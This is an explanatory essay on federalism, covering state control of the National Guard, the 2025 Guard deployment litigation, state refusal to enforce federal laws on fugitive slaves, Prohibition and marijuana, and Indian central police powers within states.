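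Later tests have moved away from federations. In *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues (2011) ask when any dominant power, whether an empire or a national government, will delegate authority to a weaker unit. They expect more delegation where the weaker unit already has a centralised government, and they look for this pattern in colonial empires and present-day countries. In *Continuity or Change?*, Müller-Crepon (2020) tested a similar idea on British and French Africa. In eight British colonies, officials put in less administrative effort and left more power to local authorities where a centralised African state had existed before conquest. He found no such pattern in the French colonies, where the colonisers ended the ruling lines of about seven in ten precolonial states, twice the British rate. The French had a centralising blueprint and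 more administrators to carry it out, so they had less use for capable subunits.

That difference is relevant to Bednar's other objection, that Ziblatt explains how federations begin but not how they last. She notes that Germany has grown more centralised since its founding, while Italy has decentralised so much that it is starting to feel federal in practice. In 1871 the German Empire had few officials of its own, while Bavaria already had its officials in place. Ziblatt's theory doesn't rule out a centre hiring its own officials later.

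## What military power do the American states still hold?

The governor of an American state commands its National Guard, but the president can take command of it even in peacetime. The Guard descends from the militias on which Madison relied and consists mostly of part-time soldiers, whom governors call out for floods, fires and riots. The king of Bavaria commanded his own army on similar terms, except that the German emperor took it over only in war.

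### From private muskets to a federal reserve

In May 1792 Congress passed two militia laws. One required nearly every free, able-bodied white man between 18 and 45 to enrol in his state's militia and buy his own gun. The other let the president call the militia out against invasion, insurrection or serious obstruction of federal law.

Governors first refused a federal call for militia in 1812, when Madison was president. Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island would not hand over militiamen for the war against Britain. Governor Caleb Strong of Massachusetts consulted the judges of his state's highest court, who advised that governors could decide for themselves whether there was an invasion to repel. Madison had predicted something close to this in 1788, with several neighbouring states obstructing the federal government together, except that Congress had lawfully declared this war.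 That October many New York militiamen refused to cross the Niagara river into Canada, saying they had no duty to fight abroad, while the troops already across were losing a battle.

The Supreme Court rejected the governors' position in *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a case about a New York militiaman who had ignored the call, and held that the president alone decides whether an emergency exists. Governors could still send poor troops or send them late, and many states let their militias decay anyway for most of the century.

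Under a 1903 law, the states' volunteer companies, by then usually called the National Guard, received federal weapons and money if they drilled regularly and met army standards. But in 1912 the attorney general advised that the president couldn't send the Guard abroad, because the Constitution lets Congress call out the militia for only three purposes, all of them at home. So in 1916 Congress required Guard members to swear obedience to the president as well as to their governor, and allowed him to draft them into the army. Woodrow Wilson drafted them in 1917, but as individuals, which ended their membership in the state units. When the war ended, the army discharged them as civilians and the states had to rebuild their units.

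The Guard's lobby wanted the units kept together and returned to the states after a war. In 1933 Congress responded by creating a reserve of the army, the National Guard of the United States, with the same members as the state Guards. The reform gave the states their soldiers back after a war, but it also gave the federal government a permanent claim on all of them.

### One soldier, two enlistments

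Lawyers call this arrangement dual enlistment. Someone who joins the Guard in Minnesota enlists in the Minnesota Army National Guard and, at the same time, in the Army National Guard of the United States. On training weekends and during floods, she is a state soldier under the governor. If the president orders her unit into federal service, she leaves state duty and the governor has no authority over her until the federal duty ends. Her sergeant and equipment stay the same, but her orders come from Washington.

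A governor cannot keep National Guard members out of federal service by refusing to cooperate, because they have also enlisted in a federal reserve force. In 1812, Governor Caleb Strong of Massachusetts could keep his state's militia out of federal service by not sending the men.

Hamilton expected the states to keep their influence over the militia through their power to appoint its officers, and they still appoint Guard officers. But Leider (2020) points out in *Federalism and the Military Power of the United States* that a state must discharge a Guard officer who loses federal recognition, so the federal government has a say over who leads the governor's troops even in peacetime.

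In the 1980s, the governors of California and Maine refused to let their Guard members train in Honduras while the Reagan administration was backing rebels in neighbouring Nicaragua. A 1952 law gave governors that veto. Congress responded in 1986 by barring vetoes based on objections to the place, purpose, type or timing of the duty. Rudy Perpich, the governor of Minnesota, sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990). The Court reasoned that Guard members on federal duty are soldiers of the army, so the limits on calling out the militia don't apply to them.

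A governor would have more difficulty using the Guard against the federal government. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas posted his Guard outside a high school in Little Rock to keep nine Black students out. After a federal judge made him withdraw it and a mob took its place, President Eisenhower sent in paratroopers and put the whole Arkansas Guard, some 10,000 men, under federal command. Some of the guardsmen were soon protecting the students.

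### How the odds changed

In 2025 the Army National Guard had about 325,000 soldiers and the Air National Guard a little over 100,000 members. The regular army had about 450,000, and all the active armed forces together about 1.3 million. Madison had counted on at least 17 militiamen for each regular soldier. Even if the whole Guard obeyed the governors, there would be about three active-duty members for each Guard member.

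The federal army has about one soldier for every 260 people, well below Madison's ceiling of one in a hundred. The states' forces have shrunk much further relative to population, from roughly one person in six to one in 800. The Army Guard averages about 6,000 soldiers for each state and territory, and the federal government pays for nearly all of their training and equipment.

States may have soldiers whom the president can't take over in this way. Federal law lets a state keep a separate defence force at its own expense, and in *Perpich* the Court cited this to show that Minnesota could still have its own militia. About twenty states have such a force, but most are small groups of volunteers who help after storms. They also need the consent of Congress, since the Constitution forbids a state to keep troops in peacetime without it.

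### Did Congress have the right to do this?

Leider, a law professor, argues that the federal government evades three limits in the Constitution's military clauses: the separation of the "Armies" from the "Militia", the short list of purposes for which it may call out the militia, and the states' choice of militia officers. In his view, the Army Reserve is a national militia under another name. Dual enlistment turns militia members into army soldiers whenever that is convenient, and conscription lets the federal government take everybody else.

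Leider's argument depends on what makes a force a militia. If it is part-time service by citizens, the Guard and the Army Reserve are both militias, and the constitutional restrictions on militias apply to them whatever Congress calls them. The Supreme Court has taken a different view for over a century. In the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918), it upheld the wartime draft and treated the power to raise armies as not limited by the Constitution's militia provisions. In *Perpich* it compared dual enlistment with Congress's 1792 decision to have militiamen arm themselves, and called both permissible. Leider notes that the justices assumed dual enlistment was valid rather than formally upholding it, though he accepts that they left little doubt about its validity.

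He may be right about what the founders meant, but the Court's position has practical reasons behind it. He concedes the main one, that untrained men performed poorly in the Revolutionary War. He also describes the militia as a hybrid that the founders "mostly nationalized". If so, dual enlistment took away a safeguard that was already partly under federal control, and the states lost less than a reader of *Federalist 46* might suppose.

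He also concludes that the states' loss was a loss for Congress. A large national reserve lets a president begin military action without first asking Congress for troops. This link between federalism and the separation of powers was part of the disputes of 2025, because the states' best argument was that the president had taken a power belonging to Congress.

### Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

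In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles led to some violence, President Trump took 4,000 members of the California National Guard into federal service over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections. According to Fortune (2025), no president had deployed a state's Guard without its governor's permission since 1965, when Lyndon Johnson used Alabama's to protect civil rights marchers.

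Trump relied on section 12406 of Title 10 of the US Code, which nobody had used against a governor's wishes before, as Jurist's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* notes. It lets the president call up the Guard if there is an invasion, if there is a rebellion or the danger of one, or if the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The statute is narrower than the Insurrection Act, which Trump did not invoke and which lets presidents use regular troops as well as the Guard to enforce federal law.

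Troops arrived on 8 June, California sued on 9 June, and on 12 June Judge Charles Breyer ordered Trump to return control of the Guard to the state (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). A week later, in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended Breyer's order. They held that judges could review the president's decision but had to defer to it heavily, asking little more than whether his view of the facts and law was plausible and honest. They also found that an order to the state's adjutant general, who runs the Guard day to day, probably satisfied the requirement that such orders go "through" the governor. So a governor can't stop a call-up by declining to pass it on.

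That autumn another panel of the same court relied on this standard to let Trump call up 200 Oregon Guard members for Portland. Judge Jay Bybee objected in a long statement that the Ninth Circuit (2025) published with its order. He argued that judges should read the militia power together with the Constitution's promise that the federal government will protect a state against domestic violence when the state asks for help. He wrote that the founders had debated the two clauses together, and urged his colleagues to reconsider their deference to a president who sends troops over a state's objection. The evidence for the Portland deployment included data that the Justice Department later admitted was false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard*.

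In Chicago, Trump called up 300 Illinois Guard members on 4 October and brought in others from Texas a day later, with the Texas governor's approval. Hamilton had ridiculed the idea that Virginia's militia would be marched to Massachusetts, and the Texans travelled further than that. A district judge blocked the deployment. The regional appeals court let the troops remain in federal service but did not allow them to be deployed.

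The administration then asked the Supreme Court to lift the block, and on 23 December the Court refused. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the Court began with the meaning of "regular forces". The government took the words to mean civilian officers such as immigration agents, but the majority thought they probably meant the regular military. If so, the president may call the Guard only when he cannot execute the laws with the military, and this condition makes sense only where the military could legally execute them. The Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids the military from doing so unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it, and the government named no such permission. It claimed an inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings, but it had long maintained that protecting them doesn't count as executing the laws, so it could not meet the statute's condition.

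Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that Illinois had agreed in the lower courts that the phrase meant civilian officers, and that the Court had ruled for the state on an argument the Court came up with itself. He also found it odd that Guard members could apparently arrest immigrants under the statute but could not protect the officers who do so. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the outcome on narrower grounds. He doubted that the majority's reading would let the president call the Guard if a mob were about to storm the federal courthouse in Philadelphia and the army were too far away to help. Kavanaugh also warned that presidents might now send regular soldiers instead. That possibility weakens the states' victory, and Trump had already sent Marines to Los Angeles in June.

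Still, the order had quick effects. On 31 December Trump announced that he would withdraw the Guard from Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago, and California regained control of its troops after the administration stopped contesting the point, as Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom's Control* (2025) reports. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the government's Portland appeals at the government's request (Chief Judge Murguia, *Oregon v. Trump*, 2026).

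The Trump administration tried to drop the Los Angeles appeal too, but the panel refused. On 23 October 2026 the same three judges who had sided with Trump in June 2025 ruled against him by two to one. The fullest account is *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), on the conservative site RedState. Judges Jennifer Sung and Eric Miller followed the Supreme Court on "regular forces" and rejected the claim of rebellion, because scattered violence at protests was not an organised uprising against the government. They found that Trump had taken a power that belongs to Congress and had violated California's rights under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers the Constitution doesn't give the federal government.

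Judge Mark Bennett dissented because he thought the court should have let the government withdraw its appeal instead of settling constitutional questions that could wait. He didn't defend the deployment. The majority feared that a party could escape an unwelcome precedent by dropping its appeal and then make the same arguments in the next case. Bennett and Miller are both Trump appointees.

The ruling upholds a preliminary injunction, so there has been no final judgment, but it binds later panels in the western states. News reports up to early November 2026 mentioned neither a rehearing request nor a Supreme Court appeal, though the government still had time for both. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, expects little immediate effect because the troops had gone home long before. He thinks the ruling matters mainly because it confirms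 that judges can review such call-ups with only limited deference to the president.

### What the courts protected

Newsom never ordered his troops to disobey, and nobody expected him to. California sued to get its Guard back, and the federal government gave way because a court had ruled against it. That counts against the view that states need their own force to restrain the federal government, at least while presidents obey judges. But getting the Guard back took more than six months, during which the troops were under federal command. Illinois did better because the judges in its case were less deferential from the start.

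The protection also depends on the statute, since most of the reasoning in both rulings concerns conditions that Congress wrote into section 12406 and could loosen. California's Tenth Amendment claim might survive such a change, but the majority seems to have tied it to the president's breach of the statute. The president could also still invoke the Insurrection Act, which Kavanaugh noted the Supreme Court's order didn't address.

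Washington, DC, gives some idea of what happens without a governor, because the president always commands its Guard. Trump deployed it in August 2025, and several Republican governors sent troops from their own states to join it. A federal judge ruled against the deployment that November, but an appeals court let it continue during the case and heard arguments on 14 October 2026. According to *Hegseth Authorizes National Guard To Use Military Vehicles, Boats, Patrol Cars* (Frudd, 2026), the Pentagon has extended the mission to January 2029, at a projected extra cost of $1.4 billion, and has authorised the troops to use up to 60 marked patrol cars.

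## What happens when states refuse to enforce a federal law?

A governor can't keep the state's Guard soldiers from the president, but the state can still refuse to help enforce federal law. American states have done this on a large scale with the law for returning escaped slaves, the ban on alcohol in the 1920s and the ban on marijuana.

### Returning people to slavery

The Constitution obliged free states to give up people who had escaped slavery in other states. Under a federal law of 1793, a slaveholder or his agent could seize an escaped person and ask a federal judge or local magistrate for a certificate to take the person back. There were few federal judges, so in most places the law depended on state magistrates, and on county jails to hold people before a hearing.

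In 1837 a slave catcher named Edward Prigg took Margaret Morgan and her children from Pennsylvania to Maryland without a certificate, and Pennsylvania convicted him under its kidnapping law. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842). Justice Joseph Story wrote that the return of fugitive slaves was a federal matter, which states could not obstruct. But he added that the federal government could not require state officers to help, and that state legislatures could forbid them to. Massachusetts did so in 1843 and Pennsylvania in 1847, through personal liberty laws that barred slaveholders from using state jails and kept magistrates from hearing their claims.

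Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, commissioners appointed by federal courts took over from state magistrates who no longer heard fugitive slave claims. The commissioners decided cases without a jury or testimony from the person whose freedom was at stake. They earned ten dollars for sending someone to slavery and five for refusing. Federal marshals could order bystanders to help them, and anyone who hid a fugitive risked six months in jail.

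In May 1854 marshals in Boston arrested Anthony Burns, who had escaped from Virginia. Two nights later a crowd attacked the courthouse and a guard died. According to Famous Trials' *The Surrender of Anthony Burns*, the mayor first told his police not to help the marshal but later committed both the police and the state militia. *A lesser known Memorial Day* (Magness, 2013) describes more than 2,000 men gathering to take Burns to his ship, including Marines, an army artillery unit and several hundred newly deputised marshals. The regular army then had about 10,000 men, most of them on the western frontier, so the federal government could not have done this in many cities at once.

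Long Road to Justice's *Anthony Burns and the Fugitive Slave Act* puts the cost of returning Burns to slavery at $40,000. The Liberator's *Cost of Burns' Rendition*, which the abolitionist newspaper reprinted from a Washington paper in November 1854, gives nearly $27,000 for the extra police and soldiers alone. Even the lower figure is more than thirty times the $800 for which Burns, writing from jail, said his owner would sell him.

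Stanley Campbell's history *The Slave Catchers* (1970) documents 332 people seized as fugitives in the 1850s. Slaveholders took 141 south without any federal hearing. Of the other 191, federal tribunals sent back 157 and freed 11, crowds rescued 22, and one escaped. So once a case reached a federal official, the slaveholder won about four times in five, regardless of the state's position. But slaveholders reported roughly 1,000 escapes in the 1850 census and 800 in the 1860 census, which suggests some 9,000 over the decade. The 298 recorded returns are about 3 per cent of that, although many of the 9,000 never reached the North.

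State refusal may therefore have done more to discourage slaveholders from trying than to defeat those who did. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for states to resist federal law, argues that the expense of the Burns case deterred others. Indiana and Illinois did not pass personal liberty laws, contrary to the Center's claim that every northern state did so as a result of the case. Massachusetts passed a much stricter one in 1855, and no slaveholder recovered anyone from the state through a federal hearing again.

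Wisconsin did more than refuse to cooperate. Its supreme court declared the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 unconstitutional and freed Sherman Booth, a newspaper editor whom federal marshals were holding for helping a fugitive escape from a Milwaukee jail. In *Ableman v. Booth* (1859), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that a state court can't release a federal prisoner. Since then it has been fairly clear that a state may refuse to help federal officers but may not take prisoners away from them.

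### Two hundred and fifty agents for New York

The ban on alcohol needed far more policing, because anyone could run a still or sell whisky. The Eighteenth Amendment, which took effect in January 1920, gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce the ban. Dowling's *Concurrent Power Under the Eighteenth Amendment* notes that the term was new to the Constitution. Congress passed the Volstead Act to enforce the ban and hired a small force, expecting the states to do most of the everyday work. At first the states seemed willing. According to the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), which President Herbert Hoover had ordered, 33 states already had bans of their own and 12 added them. Maryland never passed an enforcement law.

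New York repealed its Prohibition enforcement law in 1923. According to Kyvig's *Repealing National Prohibition* (1979), supporters argued that repeal would stop the state and federal governments from both prosecuting a person in New York for the same drink, which the Supreme Court had allowed the year before. They also argued that the Eighteenth Amendment allowed states to enforce the ban but did not require them to. Governor Al Smith, who had presidential hopes and knew that either choice would lose him support, signed the bill on 1 June after a month of hesitation. He said that state officers must still uphold the federal law, though all cases would now go to federal courts. American Heritage's *1923 Seventy-five Years Ago* (1998) reports that repeal left enforcement mainly to about 250 federal agents instead of 25,000 state and local officers. State enforcement had achieved little even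 before repeal, if one supporter was right that 13,000 indictments had produced only 18 convictions.

Beienburg, in *Enactment of State Prohibition Laws, 1851-1924*, lists the states that followed. Nevada replaced its law in 1923 with one so defective that the state's courts predictably struck it down. Montana repealed its law in 1926, Wisconsin in 1929 and Massachusetts in 1930, and nine more states did so in 1932. Other states kept their laws but did little to enforce them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-First Amendment and the End of Prohibition, Part 2* (2023) finds that fewer than half of the states ever funded their own enforcement, often because they preferred to spend the money elsewhere. In St. Louis in 1926, nearly 490 people pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial in liquor cases, and four of them went to jail.

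The federal government responded by hiring. *U.S. Affairs*, a news cable from June 1923, reported that Washington would send the biggest enforcement staff it could to New York. Nationally, the staff grew from 1,512 in 1920 to 2,836 in 1930, and the budget from $3.1 million to $15 million, about a tenth of which went to narcotics. The quality of the staff was poor. When they had to sit civil service examinations in 1927, 59 per cent failed. By mid-1930 the service had dismissed 1,604 people for causes such as bribery and theft, about one in eleven of all its appointees.

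Even the larger force had only one officer for every 43,000 Americans. It made many arrests, and yearly federal convictions doubled from about 18,000 in 1921 to 37,000 in 1926. But the federal courts could not handle so many small cases and settled most of them through guilty pleas with light penalties. In the year to June 1930, 41 per cent of liquor convictions nationwide led to some form of imprisonment, but in three crowded city districts only 4 to 6 per cent did. The Commission found good whisky on sale almost everywhere at prices that people of means could afford. It concluded that the country had "virtual local option", meaning each area in practice decided for itself whether to be dry. The Twenty-First Amendment ended national prohibition in December 1933.

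The federal government did not return to its old size after Prohibition. The historian Lisa McGirr argues in *An Experiment in Federal Centralization* (Balkinization, 2024) that the period's new institutions, including a growing FBI and the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, permanently increased federal authority. The states had defeated a federal law by withholding their police, which gave the federal government a reason to expand its own.

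### Why Congress cannot order the states to help

Story's remark in *Prigg* that the federal government could not oblige state officers to work for it took 150 years to become a general doctrine. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a federal law that made any state without a plan for its radioactive waste take ownership of the waste. The Court held that Congress may regulate people directly but may not order a state to regulate them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave the practical reason that state officials would otherwise take the blame for decisions that federal politicians had made.

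*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to individual officers. Congress had told local police chiefs and sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready, and two sheriffs sued. The Court ruled for them by five votes to four.

*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) concerned a federal law that barred most states from authorising sports betting. New Jersey wanted to repeal its own ban. The federal government argued that Congress had only prohibited the state from acting. The Court held that forbidding a legislature to repeal a law is as much a command as telling it to pass one.

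The dissenters in *Printz* cited Hamilton's expectation in *Federalist 27* that state officials would help to enforce federal law. Justice John Paul Stevens predicted that if the federal government couldn't use state officers, it would hire more of its own and become stronger, roughly as it had in the 1920s. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed to Switzerland, Germany and the European Union, where member governments carry out much of the central law and many people think this protects their independence better than a central bureaucracy would.

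The anti-commandeering rule also leaves Congress free to attach conditions to federal money, so it can often pay states to do what it can't order them to do. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let it withhold 5 per cent of some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one per cent of its budget. In 2012, however, the Court ruled that Congress could not take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money, which pays for poor people's health care, for refusing to expand the programme. That threat put more than 10 per cent of an average state's budget at risk, and the Court considered it coercion. The Court has not said where between those figures a threat becomes coercive.

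### Marijuana after the states stepped back

Congress banned marijuana nationally in the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 and relied on local police to enforce the ban. In the late 2000s, American police made more than 800,000 marijuana arrests a year, and federal agents made about one in a hundred of them. In a state where one in a hundred users is arrested each year, the risk would fall to about one in ten thousand if the state and its cities stopped making these arrests and federal agents continued as before.

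California's voters removed the state penalties for medical marijuana use in 1996, and thirteen states had such laws by 2009. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but *On the Limits of Supremacy* (2009), by the legal scholar Robert Mikos, explains why these laws stand. Mikos compares them with having no state law on the subject, a test he calls the "state-of-nature benchmark", according to Reason. A state that merely stops punishing something leaves its residents where they would be with no state law at all. To override the repeal, Congress would have to make the state keep its ban, which the anti-commandeering rule forbids. In *Murphy*, the Supreme Court later accepted much the same reasoning for gambling.

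The argument doesn't protect everything a state might do. The Controlled Substances Act overrides state laws only where there is a "positive conflict" with them. Reason's *Even the Supreme Court's Super-Elastic Commerce Clause Cannot Force States to Ban* reports Mikos's view that such a conflict would arise if state officials grew or handed out the drug. Lawyers still disagree about whether licensing private shops creates one.

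Federal agents raided marijuana growers and sellers in California, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress may ban even marijuana that patients grow for themselves. In 2011 federal prosecutors in California wrote to the landlords of marijuana shops, threatening to seize their buildings, and many shops closed. But in 2013 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to leave most state-regulated businesses alone, and when it withdrew that advice in 2018, no general crackdown followed.

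Since December 2014 Congress has also barred the department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the ban stops federal prosecutions of people who fully comply with those laws. The court added in a footnote that state laws cannot permit what federal law prohibits. Blackman (2016), in *The Supremacy Clause Does Not Prohibit States From Legalizing Controlled Substances*, objects that this is not quite correct, because a state can legalize the drug under its own law, though its residents still risk federal charges.

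By the winter of 2025–26 nearly half the states had full licensing systems for recreational marijuana, according to a Cato Institute essay. Federal law still banned the drug, and the limit on federal enforcement spending covered only medical programmes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up marijuana's move to a less restricted class of drugs, but that would not legalise the shops. Federal law still affects them without needing many agents, because many banks avoid them for fear of money-laundering charges and the tax code denies ordinary business deductions to sellers of the most restricted drugs.

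### Power from doing the centre's work

A state that stops enforcing a federal law gains influence by withholding its work. *Uncooperative Federalism* (Bulman-Pozen and Gerken, 2009) argues that states also have influence over federal programmes they continue to run, which it calls the power of the servant. The federal government depends on state officials, who work alongside federal ones, know the programme well, and answer to voters at home.

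Their essay gives three main examples. In the 1980s and 1990s, the federal government let some states depart from its welfare rules, and their experiments with work requirements helped shape the 1996 national welfare law. California used its special permission under the Clean Air Act to set stricter emission standards for cars. After 2001, hundreds of cities and several states passed resolutions against the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law, and some told their police not to help enforce parts of it.

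Gerken argued on Balkinization (2009) that California changed national policy on car emissions because it had a subsidiary role in a federal scheme, rather than because it had independent power. If she is right, this counts against the idea that a subunit is safest when it keeps its administration separate. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken suggest that weaker protection against commandeering might produce stronger dissent, presumably because states would then take part in more federal programmes and have to resist from within them instead of opting out.

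The weakness of this position is that states carrying out federal policy have power only as long as the federal government tolerates it. Congress can withdraw the permission it gave California, and the welfare experiments needed federal approval. The states and cities that passed the Patriot Act resolutions needed no permission, but federal agents could mostly do without their help.

### Did refusal defeat these laws, or did public opinion?

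Unpopular laws tend to fail everywhere, and states seldom refuse to enforce popular ones. The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement wrote that state co-operation depended largely on public sentiment, so refusal and hostile opinion usually came together. Some of its evidence lets us partly separate their effects.

Kansas had banned alcohol for fifty years, and its law was stricter than the federal one. A federal survey in 1930 rated enforcement "fairly normal" in 101 of the state's 105 counties, but "bad" or at best "fair" in the counties with its chief cities and "bad" in its mining areas. State law was the same everywhere, so the difference was probably due to local opinion, though liquor is also easier to sell in a city. In Virginia, state officers cooperated with federal ones, yet arrests for drunkenness in Richmond rose by more than a third in five years. Maryland had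 no enforcement law and a hostile governor, but police detectives there still found offenders and held them for federal agents.

Police could help enforce prohibition without a state law and fail to enforce it with one, so the state's official position mattered less than it might seem. The Commission was nonetheless sure that federal forces could not enforce prohibition without local police. State help seems to have been necessary but not sufficient. Roberts (2001), a thesis on prohibition policy, also argues that the amendment's ambiguous wording was a major factor in the failure. The amendment made both the federal and state governments responsible for enforcement, and even in dry states many officials came to regard it as Washington's job.

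Public opinion and the Depression ended Prohibition, and Franklin Roosevelt campaigned for repeal partly because a tax on alcohol would raise money. But New York had stopped helping to enforce Prohibition ten years earlier, when hardly anyone thought repeal was possible. Kyvig quotes a lawyer's calculation that the thirteen smallest states, with five million people in total, could block repeal. Non-cooperation deserves some of the credit because it gave New Yorkers much of what they wanted long before the rest of the country agreed. A federal safeguard is supposed to do this for a local majority that cannot win nationally.

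Refusal can also change public opinion by forcing the central government to enforce the law openly. Burns passed soldiers and streets draped in black on his way to the ship. House Divided's *1854 Anthony Burns rendition* concludes that the government's tactics turned more Northerners against the Act. The businessman Amos Lawrence wrote that he and his friends had gone to bed conservative Whigs and "waked up stark mad abolitionists". According to the Congressional Research Service, violent police raids and wiretaps also reduced support for Prohibition.

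A shortage of federal staff explains the survival of state marijuana markets less well than it explains any other case. Federal agents could never have arrested every user, but states that license shops also publish their addresses. The campaign in California suggested that a few hundred agents and some letters to landlords could close most of them. The shops survive largely because officials and Congress have chosen not to do this, and public opinion explains much of that choice. In Gallup's polls, support for legalisation rose from about a quarter of Americans in the mid-1990s to about two-thirds by 2020. California acted before most of that rise and may have helped to cause it by showing people elsewhere what legal marijuana looked like, though we can't know how opinion would have changed without California.

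### The same tool for opposite causes

South Carolina claimed a right to nullify the federal tariff in 1832, but in 1860 it gave northern states' refusal to return fugitive slaves as a reason for leaving the Union. In 1923 some editors compared New York's repeal of its Prohibition enforcement law to South Carolina's nullification, while American Heritage notes that the Richmond *Times-Dispatch* praised the repeal as a victory for state sovereignty. Cities that keep their jails out of immigration enforcement rely on the same doctrine as the sheriffs in *Printz*, who did not want to help enforce federal gun control. Mikos applies his argument to abortion and firearms as well as marijuana. In *Prohibition, the Constitution, and States’ Rights*, Beienburg writes that many of the politicians who attacked Colorado's legalisation of marijuana often invoke the Tenth Amendment themselves.

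A state's refusal can also cause problems for its neighbours. The Commission complained that places which didn't enforce the alcohol ban caused trouble for others. Nebraska and Oklahoma made a similar complaint when they asked the Supreme Court to strike down Colorado's marijuana licensing. They said the drug was crossing their borders and their own police had to deal with it. The Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

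## What can central police do inside resisting states?

When New York stopped enforcing Prohibition in 1923, the federal government hired more agents, but never enough to enforce the ban nationwide. A central government that spent more might manage without the states' help. India's central government employs about a million armed police and runs two investigative agencies that often work in states governed by opposition parties. The United States has roughly doubled its force of immigration officers since the start of 2025 and has sent thousands of them into states that refuse to help.

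### A million police and few detectives

India's constitution assigns police and public order to the states, but it has nothing like the American anti-commandeering rule. Article 256 requires every state to comply with Parliament's laws and lets the Union give states directions to ensure they do.

India's states employ roughly 2.1 million police. The Union's armed police forces have about a million posts, tens of thousands of them vacant, so there is nearly one central police officer for every two state officers. In the United States the ratio for ordinary police work is about one to seven. But most of India's central police guard borders, airports and factories or fight insurgents, and they train more like soldiers than detectives. If a central patrol catches a thief in Kerala, it hands him over to the state police, whose stations register and investigate crimes.

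Since 1976 the constitution has expressly allowed the Union to send its forces into a state "in aid of the civil power". In *Naga People's Movement of Human Rights v. Union of India* (1997), a case about the army's special powers in the north-east, the Supreme Court held that such forces may help the state's authorities but not replace them. States usually ask for central police themselves, for elections or riots. The Union maintains that it can send them without a request, though it has seldom insisted on this.

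The Union has been more assertive at the borders. In October 2021 the Home Ministry widened the belt in which the Border Security Force may search, seize and arrest from 15 to 50 kilometres in Punjab, West Bengal and Assam, and narrowed it from 80 to 50 in Gujarat. The wider belt covers about half of Punjab. The Union cited drones carrying drugs and weapons, and said it wanted one distance for every state. The assemblies of Punjab and West Bengal passed resolutions against the change, and Punjab sued. The change took less from the states than their politicians claimed, because the state police kept all their powers inside the belt and the Force must still hand the people it arrests to another agency for investigation.

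| Central body | Posts, roughly | What it needs inside a state |
|---|---|---|
| Central Reserve Police Force (riots, elections, insurgency) | 325,000 | Usually a request from the state, and local police to investigate any crime |
| Border Security Force | 265,000 | No consent inside the border belt, but usually local police to take over its prisoners |
| Central Bureau of Investigation | 7,300 | The state's consent, unless a senior court orders the investigation |
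| Enforcement Directorate | 2,000 | No consent, but another agency must first have recorded a crime |

### Consent, and how far withdrawing it helps

The two smallest bodies cause most of the disputes. One is the Central Bureau of Investigation, which handles corruption and other serious crime. Its powers come from a 1946 law about the Delhi police, which bars it from working in a state without that state's consent. Most states used to give general consent, which covered whole classes of cases in advance. If a state withdraws general consent, the Bureau must ask for its consent in each new case.

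At the end of 2024 eight states were withholding consent: Jharkhand, Karnataka, Kerala, Meghalaya, Punjab, Tamil Nadu, Telangana and West Bengal. Opponents of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which leads the Union government, ran all of them except Meghalaya. Whether a state consents tends to depend on which party governs it. Maharashtra withdrew consent in 2020 under an opposition coalition and restored it in 2022 after that coalition fell. In July 2022, before Maharashtra restored consent, the Union government told Parliament that 221 requests for consent were pending, most of them in that state.

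Withdrawing consent doesn't always keep the Bureau out of a state. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that withdrawal doesn't stop investigations already under way, and in 2010 that the Supreme Court and the states' high courts can order the Bureau to investigate in a state without the state's consent. The Calcutta High Court has repeatedly ordered such investigations in West Bengal. West Bengal has sued the Union over cases that the Bureau opened after 2018 without the state's consent, and in July 2024 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the suit.

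Local police can obstruct central officers more directly. In February 2019 Bureau officers went to the home of Kolkata's police commissioner to question him about a collapsed investment scheme. His own force detained them for some hours, and Mamata Banerjee, the state's chief minister (the elected head of its government), began a sit-in on the street. The standoff led the Supreme Court, two days later, to order the commissioner to answer the Bureau's questions in Shillong, a neutral venue in another state, and to protect him from arrest for the time being.

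The Enforcement Directorate doesn't need a state's consent, because the 2002 national law under which it investigates money laundering has no consent clause. Its officers can summon and arrest people, conduct searches and freeze property. A judge may grant bail only after finding reasonable grounds to believe that the accused is not guilty, which is hard to show before a trial. The Supreme Court upheld nearly all of these powers in 2022. In February 2024 it told several of Tamil Nadu's district collectors, the state's senior local administrators, to answer the Directorate's summonses even though the state government was challenging the summonses in court.

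Even so, the Directorate can pursue laundering only if another agency has recorded an earlier crime, such as bribery. In April 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a Directorate case over liquor sales in Chhattisgarh because it rested on a tax complaint, which did not qualify. By then the BJP had won the state from the Congress party, and the state's police had registered a suitable case using the Directorate's own information. The Directorate soon opened a new investigation. Under a hostile state government, it could have waited much longer for such a case, or until the Bureau found a way to register one.

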